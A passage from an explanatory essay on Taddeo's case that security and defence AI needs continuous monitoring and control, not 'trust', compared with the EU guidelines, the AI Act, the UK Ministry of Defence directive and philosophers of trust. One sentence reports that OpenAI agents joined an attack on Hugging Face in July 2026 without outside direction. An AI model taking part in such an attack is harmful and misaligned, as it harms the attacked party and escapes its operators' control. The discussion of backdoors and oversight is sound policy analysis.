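| Taddeo and colleagues, 2019 | Required | Required, at a set level | Constant, against a clone |
| Pupillo and colleagues, 2021 | Recommended | Recommended | Constant or "punctual", against a clone |
| Taddeo and colleagues, 2021 | Optional | Optional | Required, with a baseline model as one option |
| UK Ministry of Defence, 2024 | Not required | Not required | Required at an "appropriate rate", without a clone |

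Pupillo and colleagues recommended that standards focus on the reliability of AI rather than its trustworthiness, and listed all three measures as ways to achieve this. But they allowed "punctual checks" as an alternative to parallel monitoring. "Punctual" here probably means "at particular moments", like the French *ponctuel*. The 2019 paper had ruled this out by requiring constant and "not merely regular" monitoring. Occasional checks take fewer resources, but they miss a lot. In the example above, a provider that compared a random 1 per cent of the day's decisions would have about a 5 per cent chance of catching any of the five differences caused by the attack.

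The defence article includes "reliable AI systems" among five ethical principles. Defence organisations must monitor the tasks they delegate to AI, but the measures from 2019 appear only in a list of what monitoring "may include". One item on this list is "mandatory forms of adversarial training", so it is unclear whether the training is required. Taddeo and colleagues accept that defence organisations will buy AI from outside suppliers. They ask for independent scrutiny of those suppliers and a traceable record of how a system was developed, which is closer to the Ministry's later approach than to in-house development.

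The article improves in one respect on the 2019 paper, which did not specify how much control reliance needs. Taddeo and colleagues require, at minimum, a person who understands how the system works and can "unplug" it in time. They rule out "fire and forget" uses of AI. These principles cover cybersecurity and back-office work, and the group left AI in weapons for later research.

Taddeo's book *The ethics of artificial intelligence in defence* (Oxford University Press, 2024) has a chapter on ethical principles for defence AI. The central difficulty it addresses is the "predictability problem", according to Iraj Abid's 2026 review for Modern Diplomacy. Unpredictable behaviour comes partly from machine learning itself, but also from how organisations prepare data, combine people with machines and use systems in changing conditions. Taddeo therefore wants ethical principles to apply from procurement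 to retirement, whereas the 2019 requirements covered only design, development and deployment.

In a 2025 Oxford Internet Institute podcast, *How Can AI Be Deployed Ethically in the Defence Sector?*, Taddeo argued that people cannot fully control what they cannot fully predict, so defence needs standards for how much predictability is enough. This complicates the 2019 position, in which control was the remedy for unpredictable behaviour. The two views are compatible if control means the power to stop a system rather than to steer its every move. But that power is useful only if someone notices the system's mistakes. In her interview with Sutcliffe, Taddeo asked whether organisations have staff with enough training to notice them and enough time and autonomy to intervene.

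JSP 936 shares the general aim. The UK Ministry of Defence says that trusting AI does not mean giving up all control to it. The Ministry requires tests of both old and new behaviour after an update, and it wants planners to work out how they will control any system that learns during use. Where a team has tested a system in one environment and will use it in another, it must analyse the differences, which would apply equally to a clone in controlled conditions. The Ministry is stricter than the 2019 paper in one respect, because it forbids defence organisations from adopting AI at all if the difficulty of assuring a system creates too much risk. However, the directive's cover note describes many of its demands as an "ideal end state" because the supporting tools are still in development.

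Taddeo has several links with the Ministry. Its research laboratory, Dstl, funded work on the defence article, although according to the funding note the contents should not be treated as Ministry policy. She sits on the Ministry's ethics panel for AI, and she and two co-authors used the Ministry's AI principles to illustrate a method for putting such principles into practice (Taddeo, 2024). But the directive's reference list includes none of her work, and monitoring, retesting and documented data are common enough precautions that the Ministry could have arrived at them independently.

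## The dispute over "trustworthy AI"

An organisation could adopt all three requirements and still call the result "trustworthy AI", the label that the EU, the US and others use for AI that meets a list of ethical and technical requirements. Taddeo thinks the label is a mistake. In the 2019 paper, Taddeo and colleagues objected that new standards for AI "all seek to elicit human trust in AI systems". They had in mind a US executive order on AI, the EU's Cybersecurity Act, the European Commission's ethics guidelines for AI and a report by the engineering association IEEE. Their objection has four steps:

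1. Trusting a system means delegating a task to it with little or no control.
2. Standards designed to win users' trust therefore encourage users to give up control.
3. Giving up control over security AI is dangerous, because attackers can corrupt it without anyone noticing.
4. So standards for security AI should not aim to win users' trust.

Most of the dispute concerns the second step, which works only if the people who write the standards, or the users who read them, understand "trust" as Taddeo does. The paper itself uses the word in more than one sense. It accepts that users' trust is "important to foster adoption", which seems to mean their confidence in a product, not unsupervised delegation. Users can have that confidence and still want supervision, just as an airline passenger may have every confidence in the captain and still want a co-pilot.

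By September 2020 Taddeo had extended the objection from security to AI in general. In *Our goal shouldn't be to build merely 'trustworthy' AI* (2020), an interview with the technology site The Next Web, she said of unsupervised delegation, "That's not what we want from AI." She wanted processes that make AI reliable, and praised the OECD for recommending continuous monitoring in its AI principles. But the OECD published these as principles for the "responsible stewardship of trustworthy AI", so a document she praised combines the "trustworthy" label with the control she wants.

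Two months later, in a talk hosted by the analyst firm KuppingerCole, Taddeo denied that AI has to be trustworthy before people will adopt it. She attributed this claim to the 2019 paper, which had made the weaker point that standards should not aim at trust. The stronger claim has some support. In *In AI We Trust Incrementally* (2019), Ferrario, Loi and Viganò observe that most users of AI products either don't know that AI is involved or have no real alternative. Such people have adopted AI without much confidence in it. But they don't supervise it, so they come close to trusting it in Taddeo's technical sense. Her 2017 view that nobody has the resources to supervise every run of an algorithm also suggests that wide adoption needs this kind of trust.

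Taddeo opened the talk by setting aside the singularity and existential threats as science fiction. She defined AI as technology that behaves as if it were intelligent, without human intuitions, feelings or memories, and warned that people who regard it as another form of humanity may blame it for failures that are the responsibility of humans. The warning is sensible, but it doesn't rule out existential risk, because humans could lose control of a machine that has no feelings. Her definition includes autonomy and learning, which are enough to make loss of control a concern. No outside attacker directed the OpenAI agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

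Taddeo's later work on defence focuses more on predictability and control than on the label "trustworthy AI". Her slides for a 2024 talk list "levels of trust" among the ethical challenges of defence AI, alongside lack of control and lack of robustness. The phrase implies that trust is a matter of degree, but it neither repeats nor withdraws her 2020 criticism.

### The claim that machines cannot be trusted

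Taddeo's objection leaves open the possibility that some AI deserves trust. In her 2010 model, one software agent trusts another whenever the other's record is good enough. Other critics deny that a machine is the sort of thing anyone can trust.

Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher, was one of the 52 members of the expert group that wrote the European Commission's ethics guidelines. When the Commission presented them in April 2019, he called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" in a newspaper article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*. He argued that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy, and that good AI just makes an untrustworthy company's misconduct more effective. He concluded that the label served mainly to develop future markets. Yet he also thought the guidelines were the best in the world on the subject. In a 2021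 interview with Forschung & Lehre, a German magazine on higher education, he called the basic European idea "goldrichtig" (spot on) and explained that ethically trustworthy technology was meant to give Europe an edge over American and Chinese rivals.

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, develops the conceptual objection. On his analysis, people who trust someone have confidence in that person, believe the person is competent and make themselves vulnerable. They also expect the person to act out of goodwill or a sense of commitment, and may feel betrayed if let down, whereas a lift that breaks down only disappoints its passengers. Ryan argues that AI can meet the first three conditions but not the last two, because it has no feelings and cannot bear moral responsibility.

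Some philosophers drop the last two conditions and treat trust as a rational prediction. Ryan replies that this is only reliance. He borrows the example of a sexist employer who treats women on his staff well only because he fears legal penalties. The women can predict his behaviour and rely on it, but they would be wrong to call him trustworthy. People also trust without a good track record, as when former enemies sign a peace treaty.

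Taddeo's theory is one of these predictive accounts, so by Ryan's standards both sides of her distinction would be reliance rather than trust, one without supervision and the other with it. His argument also gives no reason to monitor anything, since people rely on lifts every day without watching the machinery. It would rule out trust even in a component that engineers had proved safe, whereas Taddeo could in principle allow trust in such a component. She argues from what attackers can do to AI, while he argues from what kind of thing AI is, so neither argument gives the other much support. They share one practical worry, that developers may escape blame if people treat AI as a responsible agent.

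Ryan's examples show that trust between people usually involves more than prediction, but not that the word has no other legitimate use. In ordinary English, a person can say "I trust this rope" without expecting goodwill from it.

### Defences of trust in AI

Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, doubt that examples can settle the matter, because philosophers disagree even about which relationships count as trust. They start instead with the term's uses. An algorithm that detects skin cancer may do very well in tests but perform much worse on dark skin if the training images mostly showed light skin. Doctors may also be unable to find out why it made a wrong diagnosis. Zanotti and colleagues want a word for AI that is fair, reasonably transparent and open to human oversight as well as accurate, and they think "trustworthy" is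 a good one.

They therefore treat trust in AI and trust between people as two concepts with a common core. Both require reliability and something more, and both offer some assurance to people who are vulnerable. Between people, the extra element is usually moral, such as an obligation or goodwill, while with AI it consists of features such as fairness and respect for human autonomy.

This would make human oversight part of trustworthiness, so trust and control would no longer be opposites, as they were in the 2019 argument. It would also make "reliable AI" too modest a goal. A threat detector that wrongly flagged employees from one country far more often than others could still meet all three of Taddeo's requirements, since its clone would flag the same people.

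If AI counts as trustworthy only while people oversee it, as this proposal implies, it is hard to see what they gain by trusting it. Zanotti has since separated trustworthiness from trust. According to an abstract on the site of OwnYourAI, a vendor, *AI systems should be trustworthy, not trusted* argues that developers should not aim for actual trust, because it depends on many non-rational factors that may have little to do with how trustworthy a system is. This is probably the best reply to Taddeo's second step, since a standard can require good qualities in a product without trying to make users trust it.

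Ferrario and colleagues stay closer to Taddeo's theory. They divide trust into "simple trust", the willingness to rely on something without gathering further information about it, and "reflective trust", the belief that it is trustworthy. "Paradigmatic trust" combines the two. A user can have either without the other, for example by relying on a program unchecked because there is no time to investigate it. Simple trust without reflective trust describes "trust and forget" fairly well, and better than Taddeo's 2010 definition, which requires the trustor to consider the trustee trustworthy.

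They also think Taddeo sets the bar too high by asking for a guarantee that the trustee will perform. For them it is enough that unsupervised reliance is likely to be worthwhile, given the benefit of success, the harm from failure and the cost of checking. Suppose, as a made-up example, that monitoring would prevent 80 per cent of the damage from a compromised system. A small firm would lose £50,000 if its spam filter were compromised, and monitoring the filter would cost £20,000 a year. Monitoring would save the firm £40,000 in the event of a compromise, so it is worthwhile only if the yearly chance of one is above 50 per cent. For a power company that could lose £500 million and would pay £1 million a year for monitoring, it is worthwhile if the chance is above 0.25 per cent.

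Neither organisation needs to know the exact probability. The firm can be fairly sure its risk is below 50 per cent, while the power company cannot safely assume its risk is below 0.25 per cent. So the 2019 rule about risks that nobody can assess suits the power company but not the firm. Ferrario and colleagues also concede, in Taddeo's favour, that a program that learns is arguably less trustworthy than one that doesn't, unless someone controls the learning well enough.

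Opacity may matter less than Taddeo supposes. Robertson's *AI, Trust and Reliability* (2025) defends the philosopher Baron's claim that people can appropriately trust AI they cannot explain if they have sound inductive grounds, such as a long record of success. That is plausible for a system that predicts the weather, but less helpful in security, where attackers choose the inputs.

Donati (2024) argues in *Trust, trustworthiness and the moral dimension in human-AI interactions narrative* that trust lies on a spectrum, with autonomous systems somewhere between people and ordinary objects. She thinks it is a mistake to treat a driverless car as a moral agent, but also to treat it like a bookshelf, because the car may have to "choose" whom to hit. In cybersecurity, the nearest case is a program that responds to an attack by cutting off part of a hospital's network. Applying the 2019 requirements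 would show whether the program behaved as expected, but not whether it put the right patients at risk. Donati has a point about what designers must consider, but she does not quite establish that the program itself is a partial object of trust, since the designers' duty to choose well would equally explain the moral difference between the program and an ordinary object.

*On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability* (Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues, 2026) argues that users who say they trust a machine are really trusting the network of designers, producers and regulators behind it, and that the word applies to the machine only by analogy. Applied to the 2019 argument, this would make the supplier's conduct as important as the system's behaviour. Attention to the supplier would help with a backdoor introduced during training, which an audit might reveal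 and a clone cannot, but not with poisoned data that an honest supplier had used unknowingly. Caltagirone and colleagues are close to Taddeo on policy, since they want new regulation to address AI's reliability rather than increase trust in it.

### What the official texts require

Taddeo and her co-authors close the 2019 paper by warning against standards that "seek to elicit trust (and thus forgo monitoring and control of AI)". The EU guidelines, which were already public when they submitted the paper, do not fit that description. The guidelines set out seven requirements for trustworthy AI, in order: human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, fairness, societal and environmental wellbeing, and accountability. The section on robustness mentions data poisoning.

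Floridi must have known this, because he belonged to the expert group. According to AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines*, he and the ethicist Virginia Dignum threatened to leave the group if the text kept its concerns about long-term risks, which now appear only as a hint in a footnote. In a 2019 article about the guidelines, which Caltagirone and colleagues quote, he wrote that AI "must work reliably", in ways that people can trust to benefit humanity. He evidently saw no conflict there between reliability and trust.

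NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework also makes reliability part of trustworthiness. It treats being "valid and reliable" as the basic condition for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI. Organisations often assess this through continued testing or monitoring after deployment. NIST defines a reliable system as one that performs as required without failure under given conditions. Taddeo's definition allows for unexpected behaviour, so a system could be reliable in her sense but not in NIST's.

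Much of the dispute is therefore about what words mean. The table shows how four of these vocabularies classify a threat detector that its operator believes is trustworthy.

| Vocabulary | Operator monitors the detector | Operator does not monitor it |
|---|---|---|
| Taddeo and colleagues | Reliance | Trust, and unwarranted |
| Ryan | Reliance | Reliance |
| Ferrario and colleagues | Reflective trust only | Paradigmatic trust |
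| EU guidelines | Trustworthy, if it meets the other requirements | Doubtful, because oversight is a requirement |

Taddeo and the EU guidelines would both favour the monitored detector and differ only in what they call it. The term "trustworthy AI" has not gained a settled meaning since. *The epistemologies of trust* (2026), based on a discussion among institute leaders at George Washington University, finds no widely shared definition and traces the confusion to four different worldviews. In *A Democratic View on Trustworthy AI*, Stamboliev (2026) observes that most current debates emphasise technical criteria such as accuracy and robustness, which brings the term closer to what Taddeo wants from reliability.

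Once differences in vocabulary are set aside, Taddeo and the EU guidelines still disagree about whether testing can partly replace human oversight. The guidelines treat it as a partial substitute, advising that, other things being equal, a system with less oversight needs more extensive testing and stricter governance. Taddeo's central argument is that testing cannot play that role when an attacker may have hidden a backdoor.

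The EU's AI Act, which followed the guidelines, is more specific about control. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI so that people can monitor it, override its output and stop it. Article 15 requires resilience against attacks, including data poisoning and inputs designed to deceive a model. The two articles cover most of what the 2019 paper means by control, though neither requires a clone or in-house development.

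But the Act exempts AI used solely for military, defence or national security purposes. Its recitals also exclude components used only for cybersecurity from the "safety components" of critical infrastructure that count as high-risk. Much of the AI that Taddeo wrote about therefore falls outside both articles. For other systems, the details depend heavily on harmonised standards, technical specifications that companies can follow to show compliance. These were behind schedule in November 2025, when the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules beyond their original date of August 2026. The standards matter to Taddeo's argument because "oversight" could mean anything from constant comparison with a baseline to an occasional check of a dashboard.

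### How a label might affect vigilance

Taddeo's objection is more persuasive as a prediction about users than as a description of official texts. EU policymakers want people to use more AI. An early Commission text, which Ferrario and colleagues quote, called trust "a prerequisite" for developing and using AI. Donati points out that the AI Act's stated purpose includes promoting the "uptake" of trustworthy AI. Laux and co-authors, whom Caltagirone and colleagues cite, argue that the emphasis on trustworthiness is strategic and meant to make people trust AI so that they use it more. A busy security manager may see the word "trustworthy" on a product and never read the pages about oversight.

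Research on automation bias, the tendency to defer to automated systems, makes this risk credible. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) draw on experiments to distinguish two forms. In the weak form, people follow a system's advice without consulting contrary evidence that is easy to find. In the strong form, they follow it even when they know about that evidence, which the researchers attribute to an excessive transfer of trust to the machine. They recommend tools that introduce "epistemic friction" by making operators stop and question the advice. Article 14 of the AI Act addresses the same problem by requiring that overseers be able to remain aware of their tendency to over-rely on AI.

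Automation bias is only indirect evidence about labels, because it concerns how people respond to a system's output. Researchers could test the effect of a label directly by giving two groups of security analysts the same flawed detector, telling only one group that it was certified as trustworthy AI, and comparing how many of its mistakes each group caught. If the group told about the certification caught fewer, Taddeo's second step would hold even though the standards require oversight.

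Certificates can also become outdated, because an assessor examines a particular version of a system on particular dates, while attackers keep working and suppliers keep issuing updates. Taddeo told TNW that digital ethics should be seen "more as a practice than as a thing", whereas a certificate records a single assessment. The problem is most serious in defence, where she wants the strictest control but the label "trustworthy" is nevertheless used, as in the European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025).

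Replacing "trustworthy" with "reliable" would not solve this problem, since "reliable" is just as likely to reassure buyers. A label that states the conditions of use, such as "only under continuous monitoring, by staff able to shut it down", would be more useful because buyers would know what they have to do, though suppliers may not like it.
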